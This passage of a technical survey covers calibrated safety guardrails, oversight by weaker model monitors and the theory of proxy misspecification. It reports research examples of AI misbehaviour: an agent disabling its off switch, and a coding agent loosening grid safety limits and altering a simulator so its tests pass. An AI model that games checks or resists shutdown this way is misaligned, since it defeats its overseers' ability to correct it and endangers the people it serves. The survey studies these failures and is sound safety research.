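*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for doing this. The cases must be *exchangeable*, which means every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same process satisfy this. The loss on each case must also have a known maximum *B* and must never increase with more caution. In the example, the loss is 1 if the agent runs a harmful change and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1. Lowering the threshold only moves changes from the agent to the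 engineer, so it cannot increase the loss.

Write λ for the level of caution and *L*ᵢ(λ) for the loss on case *i*. Given *n* labelled cases and a target α, the rule picks the lowest λ for which

[*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 999 labelled changes and a target of 1%, the number of harmful changes run, plus 1, must be at most 10. The company therefore uses the highest threshold at which the agent would have run at most 9 harmful changes.

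The extra *B* stands for the new change, whose label nobody knows yet. To see why the rule works, suppose somebody knew this label and chose the least cautious threshold at which the agent runs at most 10 harmful changes out of all 1,000. That threshold depends on which changes are in the set but not on their order. The new change is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the harmful changes the agent runs is at most 1%. The real threshold is at least as cautious as this hypothetical one, because 9 harmful changes among the 999 can become at most 10 among the 1,000. More caution never adds harm, so the real chance of harm is also at most 1%.

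The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier. If the risk scores are useless, the rule sets a very low threshold and the engineers do most of the work. The rule is not much stricter than it has to be. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, under some mild further conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.8% here. A much smaller target would need many more labels.

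### An average over cases

The 1% guarantee is an average over both the labelled data and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, so the chance of harm for a particular prompt or change can be higher. Suppose that 2% of changes affect the payment system, that half of these do harm, and that all other changes are harmless. If the agent runs everything, the overall rate is 1% and the company meets its target, but anyone who asks for a change to the payment system faces a 50% chance of harm. The company could calibrate payment changes separately, but it would need enough labelled payment changes to do so.

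The labelled sample can also be unusually mild. In the example with 999 changes, if no two changes share a score, the chosen threshold can have up to about a 7% chance of a true harm rate above 1.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on a program that marks polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it probably missed more than 10% in many individual splits.

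The 1% is also a share of all proposed changes, including those sent to an engineer. If the agent runs only a tenth of them, up to 10% of the changes it runs could be harmful.

### When more caution does harm

More caution sometimes increases harm. A stricter threshold might block the last step of a database migration and leave half the records in the wrong place. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if losses can rise with caution, their rule's expected loss can be close to the maximum *B*, whatever the target.

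Their remedy is to replace each case's loss at a given level of caution with the largest loss at that level or any higher one, and apply the same rule. This restores the guarantee, but it is useful only if losses nearly always fall as caution rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting the average loss in the same way. That gives a lower figure than averaging the corrected losses, but it leaves out the allowance for the new case.

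*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. First, when losses fall with caution, the chosen threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case has little effect on the result. Second, stability is enough for the guarantee. So even if losses sometimes rise with caution, another method of choosing the threshold could have a guarantee if it is stable enough. Prinster and colleagues also have to handle losses that can rise with caution, because they calibrate how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one, and a policy closer to the trusted one does not always have a lower expected loss.

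### Bounding the worst answers

A low average can hide rare, severe harm, so some methods limit *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. If 95 of 100 answers do no harm and five do 1 unit each, the average harm is 0.05, but the average over the worst 10% is 0.5.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, calibrate this measure for language models. For each prompt, the system draws several answers and keeps those whose automatic toxicity score is below a threshold. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the answers it keeps, or zero if it keeps none. Raising the threshold can only add answers, so it never lowers this loss. The method raises the threshold as long as an upper estimate of CVaR stays below the target.

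The system may then show any answer it kept, even the one that scores highest on some other proxy, because the loss already counts the worst of them. The guarantee holds however much the automatic score disagrees with people. A bad score only makes the system draw more answers before it finds one it can show. The least cautious version of the method is guaranteed only as the number of labelled prompts grows large. Two other versions have guarantees for any number of labelled prompts, but they reject more answers.

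The researchers drew 10,000 prompts from a standard set for testing toxicity and generated answers with LLaMA 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. In place of human ratings, they used scores from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, and the automatic score came from a copy they had retrained on biased data. All three versions of the method kept the average toxicity of the worst answers below every target, and they needed less sampling when the two scores agreed better. The test therefore supports the statistics, but it doesn't show how the method would work with real people's judgements.

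### Changing caution after each loss

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop this assumption by adjusting caution while the system runs. After each step *t*, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α),

where η is the step size and α is the target. With a target of 5%, a failure with a loss of 1 raises caution by 0.95η, and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.05η. It takes 19 safe steps to offset one failure.

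Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives

λ(final) − λ(initial) = η × (total loss − α*T*).

Dividing by η*T* and rearranging gives

average loss = α + [λ(final) − λ(initial)] / (η*T*).

This is plain arithmetic and holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. To turn it into a useful bound, the designers need to know that caution cannot keep rising. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe level of caution, λ(safe), and a number of steps *K*, such that whenever caution stays at or above the safe level for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α. Caution then cannot rise over such a period. Since it rises by at most η per step, it can never exceed λ(safe) + *K*η, and so

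average loss ≤ α + {[λ(safe) − λ(initial)]/η + *K*} / *T*.

If caution starts at 0, the safe level is 1, η is 0.1 and *K* is 1, the failure rate exceeds the target by at most 11/*T*. With a 5% target, the bound allows up to 16 failures in the first 100 steps (16%), but a rate of only 5.11% over 10,000 steps.

The bound can hold even if the agent is cautious at the wrong times. If η is very large, a single failure can raise caution far above the safe level, and the agent then takes the fallback action for about 19 steps before it can act recklessly and fail again. This agent meets the 5% target without being able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones.

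*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the worst cases. The system also keeps a running estimate of where the worst share of losses begins. But its guarantee tightens more slowly, because the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* instead of 1/*T*. A hundred times as many steps reduces the excess tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

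They tested this on answers from Llama 3.2-3B, again with Detoxify in place of human raters. The target was an average toxicity of 0.1 among the worst 15% of results. In one test the mix of answers stayed the same, in another it gradually became more toxic, and in the last it changed suddenly several times. The system stayed close to the target in all three. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept toxicity far below the target throughout, so it was safe but more cautious than necessary.

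### Measuring how much an action changes

A system that adjusts its caution also needs a way for caution to affect its choices. One option is a threshold on a risk score, but somebody has to train the classifier that produces the score. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty that doesn't require anyone to define harm. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

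For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the total future reward the agent could get for that goal if it took action *a* now and pursued the goal as well as possible afterwards. The penalty compares this with doing nothing:

penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|.

The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(nothing), so that the units don't matter, and then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the result. Suppose the agent that must free up space on the log server has three auxiliary goals.

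| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete logs | Compress logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about old orders | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Train a fraud detector | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Install a large program | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Deleting the logs changes these values by 9 + 8 + 4 = 21, and compressing the logs changes them by 4. The total for doing nothing is 20, so the scaled penalties are 1.05 and 0.2. Suppose deleting earns a reward of 1 and compressing earns 0.6. An agent with λ = 0.67 then scores deleting at about 0.30 and compressing at about 0.47, so it compresses the logs.

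The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down could greatly increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. Their agents had randomly generated auxiliary goals that did not specify the side effects to avoid. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, and in another world it bumped into a person. Agents with the penalty reached the goal without doing either, and as few as five random goals were enough. This suggests that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to depend on the same things.

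The agent's behaviour depended on the details of the comparison. One version compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. That agent rescued a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A version that compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing disabled its off switch, because after one step of doing nothing it could still have disabled the switch later. The version that passed all five tests compared acting with doing nothing at each step and simulated the results nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of its world.

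No perfect model of a company or city exists. Some harms also barely affect what an agent can do later. For example, publishing customers' private records might leave nearly all of the agent's options unchanged. The designers must also choose λ by hand, and the method does not bound the rate of harm.

### Calibrated collective oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine this penalty with conformal decision theory. They replace the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be any programs that score actions, such as small language models. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the fallback action's score. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

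utility − λ × penalty,

and λ goes up or down after each step by the rule of Lekeufack and colleagues.

The guarantee requires that the fallback action never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. If there are also finitely many states and actions, the agent always takes the fallback action once λ is large enough. This gives the safe level that the earlier proof needs, with *K* = 1.

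How soon the guarantee becomes useful depends on the overseers. Suppose an action's utility is 5 units higher than the fallback action's, but the overseers barely notice a difference between the two, so its penalty is only 0.01. The safe level is then at least 5/0.01 = 500. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the bound allows about 5,000 failures beyond those the target rate permits.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for usefulness, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The loss was the number of ethical violations in the chosen action minus the lowest number in any available action. The table gives averages over 10 runs of 100 steps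 in each game.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets, though slightly too high for the 5% target. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the early excess to disappear. The update pushes the violation rate towards its target even when the overseers are poor, so the rewards are better evidence than the violation rates of whether the overseers helped. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target lowered the reward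 by about a fifth.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The games have no do-nothing action, so the fallback was whichever action had the fewest violations according to Sonnet. Sonnet also supplied the labels for the loss, so the fallback had no excess violations by definition, an advantage that a real system would lack. In a separate software-engineering test, the method also kept a coding agent's rate of sabotaged changes close to its targets.

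### Late and missing labels

Harm often comes to light long after the action that caused it. Overman and Bayati prove that if each loss becomes known at most *D* steps late, the average loss over *T* steps rises by at most *D*/*T*. A delay of 30 steps thus adds at most 30 failures, however long the system runs. Thirty extra rude answers do only modest harm, but a security hole might stay hidden through thousands of later changes.

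Missed harm is a more serious problem than random labelling errors. Random errors that cancel out on average push harm above the target by an amount that shrinks over time, but errors in one direction can keep it above the target permanently. If reviewers notice only half of all harmful changes, a system that holds recorded harm at 5% allows real harm at 10%. A company that knows this can set the target at 2.5% to hold real harm at 5%. It could estimate how much harm reviewers miss by having experts examine a random sample much more closely, although people may also disagree about what counts as harm. Such an audit doesn't correct for harm that the experts overlook too.

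Researchers often replace human labels with automatic ones, which adds another source of error. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which estimates how many answers a model can give before an unsafe one appears, uses the automatic classifier Detoxify in the absence of human labels. *ProbGuard* (2026) compares several automatic judges of unsafe text. The best general-purpose language model among them had an F1 score of 0.833, where 1 means no missed unsafe text and no false alarms.

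Logs from a working guardrail are also incomplete, because when the agent hands a risky change to an engineer, nobody learns what would have happened if the agent had run it. The log can show that the threshold should be stricter, but not that a looser one would be safe. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies how to make claims about the worst losses when labels are missing selectively. In all 20 of its paired runs, choosing which missing labels to collect with a targeted method led to lower losses in the worst cases than choosing them at random. However, random collection gave slightly better predictions on average, and a constant forecast had lower losses in the worst cases than either method.

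### When deployment changes

A fixed threshold can become unsafe when the cases change. If the coding agent moves from a test server to the live one, the 999 labelled changes may be a poor guide to the damage it can now do. Retraining can also make the threshold unsafe if the agent learns to write harmful changes that the classifier scores as safe. Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their guarantee may fail when the prompts change, and suggest giving more weight to the labelled cases that best resemble the new ones. This weighting requires knowing how the prompts have changed.

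Adjusting caution after each loss avoids this requirement, but it also makes the system less cautious after safe steps, even if it could easily continue without doing any harm. The system therefore treats the target as an amount of harm it is allowed to do. Overman and Bayati simulate an agent that crosses a grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In a 70-step summer run, an agent with a fixed penalty did 88 units of harm, and one with adjustable caution did 61. In winter, the fixed agent did 19 units and the adjustable one did 55. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, because the adjustable agent also explored nearly twice as many cells. That is reasonable if people set the target as the amount of harm they will accept in exchange for more useful work, but not if they set it as an upper limit they hoped never to reach.

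### Is the fallback action safe?

Every method here needs an option that is safe when caution is at its highest. A chatbot could do great harm by refusing to answer someone who asks about overdose symptoms, though the researchers usually count silence as harmless. For a robot on a motorway, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing.

Lekeufack and colleagues partly answer this by allowing *K* steps for high caution to take effect. A robot that cannot change course immediately may still be able to within a few seconds. They also say that a safe choice is not guaranteed to exist, and that designers need domain knowledge to establish that one does. Asking a person is often the best fallback for a coding agent, as long as someone has time to answer and understands the question.

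### Failures before the average settles

A long-run average can look good even if most of the harm comes at the start. In Lekeufack and colleagues' tests with recorded pedestrian movements, the robot avoided collisions when its step size was large enough. When the step size was close to zero, its caution rose too slowly and it hit people.

A sensible reply is to start at the safe level of caution, which in the earlier example reduces the allowed excess from 11 failures to one. The agent will be less useful at first, and its designers need a good estimate of the safe level. The target rate still applies, so a 5% target allows 50 failures in every 1,000 steps. Caution keeps falling until losses occur, so the system learns which actions are dangerous by sometimes taking them. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend using it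 alongside separate checks on individual actions.

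## The case that no fixed objective is safe for a very capable system

Adjusting caution after each loss works only if the losses are small enough to learn from. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, designers could instead build a better proxy before the system starts. Some researchers argue that this will fail for a sufficiently capable system, because the system will find and exploit any errors left in the proxy.

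### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each one. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. A robot receives a fixed proxy objective that rewards some attributes and ignores at least one. It then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

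One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises from 16 to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are 0.

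Whenever the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The loss can be limited. In the example, people lose less than 2 units because no attribute can fall below 0. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition fails if, for example, utility is revenue plus well-being and resources limit that same sum to 10, because the robot can then trade one for the other forever while utility stays at 10. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared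 with the resources it uses.

The other condition is that some ignored attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes utility to or below any stated level. This is true for any optimisation method and any choice of attributes that leaves out at least one.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring actions

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without dividing the world into attributes. Their argument concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome rather than how the agent brought it about. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do.

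A designer who scores outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent is then free to use methods that nobody considered. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The looser limits reduce recorded outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

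The designers could easily patch this objective once they thought of the problem, but the paper's claim is that there are too many such problems to think of in advance.

The theorem does not cover objectives over actions, such as imitating engineers, but an agent that only imitates engineers will do little that engineers cannot. The distinction between actions and outcomes is also blurry. The paper counts logs among a coding agent's outcomes, so an objective over outcomes could penalise any action that the logs record.

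### What counts as a catastrophe

The paper measures catastrophe against two baselines. An *uninformed policy* uses no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The *contemporary value* is the highest average true reward an uninformed policy can get. The paper treats it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

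An *uninformed reward* is a score unrelated to what people want, such as the output of an untrained network. A highly capable robot that maximised it would rearrange the world in whatever way happened to score highest. The best average true reward such a robot can get is the *primordial value*. In the situations the paper is about, this is close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, while the contemporary value is much higher.

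Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold between these baselines. Performance this bad does not require malice, since an agent that deliberately minimised true reward could do far worse. An average above the threshold does not rule out occasional disasters.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since changed their minds about defining catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they call this problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. They now compare performance with two other values. *Baseline value* is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is what people get from a sequence of states that has a very simple description and no connection to their preferences.

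In a small grid world where people have been moving towards a good location, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the difference comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would later make. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 has undone half of what people had or could expect.

The change also adds a scale that distinguishes knocking over a vase from destroying a city. It does not affect the theorem below, which is an inequality about average true reward, but it does affect how confidently anyone can call a result under the theorem's threshold a catastrophe.

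### How much information a safe proxy needs

The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If its average true reward is at least the threshold *V*, then

information ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V* ‖ *v*).

The left-hand side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer who conveys what people want in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. The baseline term *v* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. KL is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *V* and *v*. The number *p* is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that an agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

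The paper explains the result with a toy case. Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes, of which 1% are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/*p* groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which group that is. The agent then finds out and picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.

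For the agent to be safe half the time, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups. A proxy that carries no information does so in 1% of them. Raising the figure to 50% takes at least

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

per group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the costs add up. Four groups need at least 9.3 bits, and a million groups need about 2.3 million.

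In the paper's construction, a larger share of policies, say 90%, lead to safe outcomes. An agent that picks a policy at random is then still safe 90% of the time, but a capable agent with a poor proxy loses this protection because it picks policies by their outcomes.

### Is that prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information, but 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, which is expensive but feasible. Requiring safety in 99% of groups raises the bound only to about 6.5 million bits. These are minimums, and a real proxy could need much more, but the theorem does not show that it would.

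The claim of "prohibitive" therefore depends on far more extreme inputs, which the paper estimates informally for a coding agent. Each outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. Any particular future is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy must cover perhaps millions or billions of them, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

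The weak part of this estimate is the figure in terabytes. The KL factor depends on how many bits it takes to single out *some* safe outcome, which depends on the rarity of safe outcomes, not their length. If 1% of terabyte-long futures were safe, singling out a safe one from a list of all such futures would take only 6.6 bits. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

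Safe futures might be that rare among all possible strings of data, since a random terabyte almost never looks like the records of a working company. But almost none of those strings describe a future that an agent could bring about, and a proxy doesn't have to rule out futures the agent can't reach. This objection conflicts with the theorem's assumption that knowing which futures are attainable gives no information about which ones people want.

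That assumption is doubtful. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that the state of the world does carry such clues, partly because people have spent a long time improving it. They also give the example of oxygen, which the Earth has and which people want because they evolved there.

### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to delete one company's records would reveal nothing about deleting another's. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable cell (or,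 if results are partly random, its best chance of landing in that cell).

Grouping outcomes into cells can greatly lower the bound, depending on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. Suppose each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, and each cell contains 10 million outcomes. If the outcomes are attainable independently of one another, the agent can almost always reach some outcome in a given cell, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. The bound stays at 2.3 million bits if all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments.

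The paper argues for the second possibility because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But two outcomes can have the same chance of being attainable without being attainable in the same environments. For example, a coding agent might keep all records safe in two futures that differ only in how customers word their requests. Both futures are equally harmless, and the agent doesn't control the wording. Which future it can reach depends on which customers it has, but it can reach the cell containing both futures either way. Much of what makes an exact future unattainable is probably this kind of harmless detail outside the agent's control, so the paper's own example seems to call for a much smaller multiplier.

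The optimistic calculation is also incomplete because it assumes that the designer and the agent already know which futures belong to each cell. Conveying which futures count as "all records safe" takes additional information, which neither version of the theorem counts.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Both versions describe an agent that always finds the best policy. Developers often stop training early and deploy the model with frozen parameters, so it does not explicitly maximise anything while it runs. It might still behave as if it did, and the paper leaves open when such systems are safe.

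The paper does prove a more hopeful result for weaker optimisation, which it calls *Goldilocks' law*. The agent starts from a uniform random choice among the best uninformed policies. It then picks the distribution over policies that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting distribution.

With λ = 0 the agent keeps choosing at random, and as λ grows it optimises harder. The theorem is that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better on average than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others.

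The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple *k* of the true reward plus random noise. Making *k* small keeps the information low. When λ is near zero, the noise pushes the agent towards better and worse policies equally often, so its effects cancel on average. The average true reward therefore rises at a rate of *k* times the average variance of true value among the starting policies.

For example, suppose half of the starting policies are worth 0.8, half are worth 0.6, and *k* is 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so raising λ from 0 to 0.1 raises the average true reward from 0.7 to about 0.7001. The paper's abstract promises "valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny. The theorem also applies to a specially constructed proxy, and it doesn't provide a way to find the right λ.

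Developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to a trusted base model. Marklund and colleagues recommend both, but note that both methods also limit how much good the system can do.

### Changing the objective along the way

The other proposal is to keep learning what people want while the agent runs. In the toy case, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits because the designer must prepare for a million groups without knowing which one is attainable. If the designer could wait until the agent had found the attainable group, the same safety might take only a few bits about that group.

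The designer could correct the agent after watching it act, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a reason to expect progress here, because it attributes AI misalignment entirely to the designer knowing something about the objective that the machine does not, whereas human employees also have desires of their own. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of whether continual learning prevents catastrophe to future work.

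Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results for a model in which a person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guarantee, because it might wreck an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain elsewhere. The guarantee improves if the robot lowers omitted attributes only as much as needed to raise the ones in the proxy. The person can then reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use.

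In the content example, this means rewarding revenue and engagement while they are low and stopping when all four values reach 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But people have to notice changes in well-being, even though the proxy omits it because it is so hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people update its objective, and it must not interfere with the updates. A very capable system could break either of the last two conditions.

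If a robot instead held every ignored attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. But it would need a complete list of those attributes, and nobody has one.

### Could learned values generalise well enough?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the danger, citing among others the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Someone who expects learned values to generalise can accept the proofs and reject the assumptions. People who learn that it is wrong to destroy a customer's records do not need a separate lesson for every database. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing may have learned the same concept, along with many others. If so, the designer has to point to concepts the model already has, which takes far less information than judging each future separately.

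*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that leaving something out of a proxy objective does not by itself make it unsafe, since the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. A chess program's objective ignores nearly everything people value, but this does no harm if the program can only move pieces.

The content example also supports this reply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers proxies that ignore an attribute, but a learned proxy is more likely to give it the wrong weight. If the proxy gives diversity and well-being half the weight of revenue and engagement, full optimisation ends with a total of about 19.0, up from 16 at the start. With a tenth of the weight, it ends at about 15.5, and the break-even weight is about 0.14. So in this case a proxy can be badly wrong about the weights and still leave people better off.

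Other work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, also finds that optimising a proxy need not backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how common extreme gaps between the goal and the proxy are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation tends to stay useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps, but can become useless or harmful as extreme gaps grow more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which the proxy becomes less informative at high scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum.

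A capable agent looks for those extreme cases, where people have the least data. As with rare errors in a guardrail, an agent that searches enough plans may find a harmful one that the proxy wrongly approves. A weaker agent that compares only a few plans would probably never find one.

Some small errors in a reward function can also matter a great deal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a reward function slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Maximising that reward leads to very poor results by the true reward function. Learned rewards are prone to this confusion because people's judgements often mix the two. For example, an engineer who approves of passing tests usually wants working software, and the difference matters little until an agent can rewrite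 the tests.

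## Can a human judgement of harm be turned into a computable measure?

An engineer can accept an agent's test results and still object to how the agent got them. That objection is a judgement of harm, and somebody must turn it into a number or a yes-or-no event before a bound can include it. Calibration needs harm labels, and worst-case planning needs reward functions. Even a quantilizer, whose bound holds for any measure of harm, is only worth using if somebody has measured the base distribution's harm and found it low.

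### From a verdict to a number

Suppose a man who has taken sleeping pills every night for two years asks a chatbot whether he can stop tonight, and the chatbot tells him to go ahead. A pharmacist reads the exchange and judges the advice unacceptable, because stopping some sleeping pills suddenly after long use can cause seizures. She would have approved the same answer if he had taken them for two nights.

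The company records her verdict as a label, 1 for harmful. The label leaves out her reason, and an answer that insults a customer also gets a 1. A system that learns from the label has to infer whether the problem was the drug, the two years or the confident tone.

The company then trains a classifier on many such labels. If the classifier sees only the answer and not the conversation, it also loses the context. If "you can stop tonight" is dangerous for one in five of the people who receive it, a perfectly trained classifier gives the answer a score of 0.2 every time, whether or not it is dangerous for that person. Showing the classifier the whole conversation would help if the man had mentioned the two years.

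A score also puts every answer in a single ranking. The pharmacist might refuse to say whether the advice about the pills is worse than an answer that reveals another patient's diagnosis. She may still refuse if the leak is made slightly less serious, although she would then call the advice about the pills worse if she had considered the two equally bad. Philosophers call options *incomparable* when neither is worse and they are not equally bad, and no single score can represent this. Designers can keep separate scores for health and privacy, but they have to combine the two whenever the system must choose between such answers.

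Finally, the company sets a threshold or takes an average. A threshold of 0.5 releases the answer to everyone, and a threshold of 0.1 withholds it from everyone. If several people label each case, an average also hides how they disagree. The same average of 0.2 could mean that all reviewers object in one case out of five, or that one reviewer out of five objects in every case. The company should ask users more questions in the first situation and settle a dispute among its reviewers in the second.

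### Harm as a shortfall

A formal definition could preserve more of the verdict by calculating harm from the facts of a case. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure how far an outcome falls below a default level of well-being. Let *u*(*o*) be the utility of what happened to a person, *u*(*o′*) the utility of what an alternative action would have led to, and *d* the default. If choosing the action over the alternative caused the difference, the harm is

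max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*)).

If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts.

In one of their examples, Alice owes a restaurant $100, the customary tip is $20, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and tips $1, she does 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 of harm, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she has $30 and tips $20, she does no harm, although $30 would have been better for the waiter. The definition separates doing harm from failing to do as much good as possible.

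Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default level of well-being. They define harm as the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, averaged over what might have happened given what did happen:

harm = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))].

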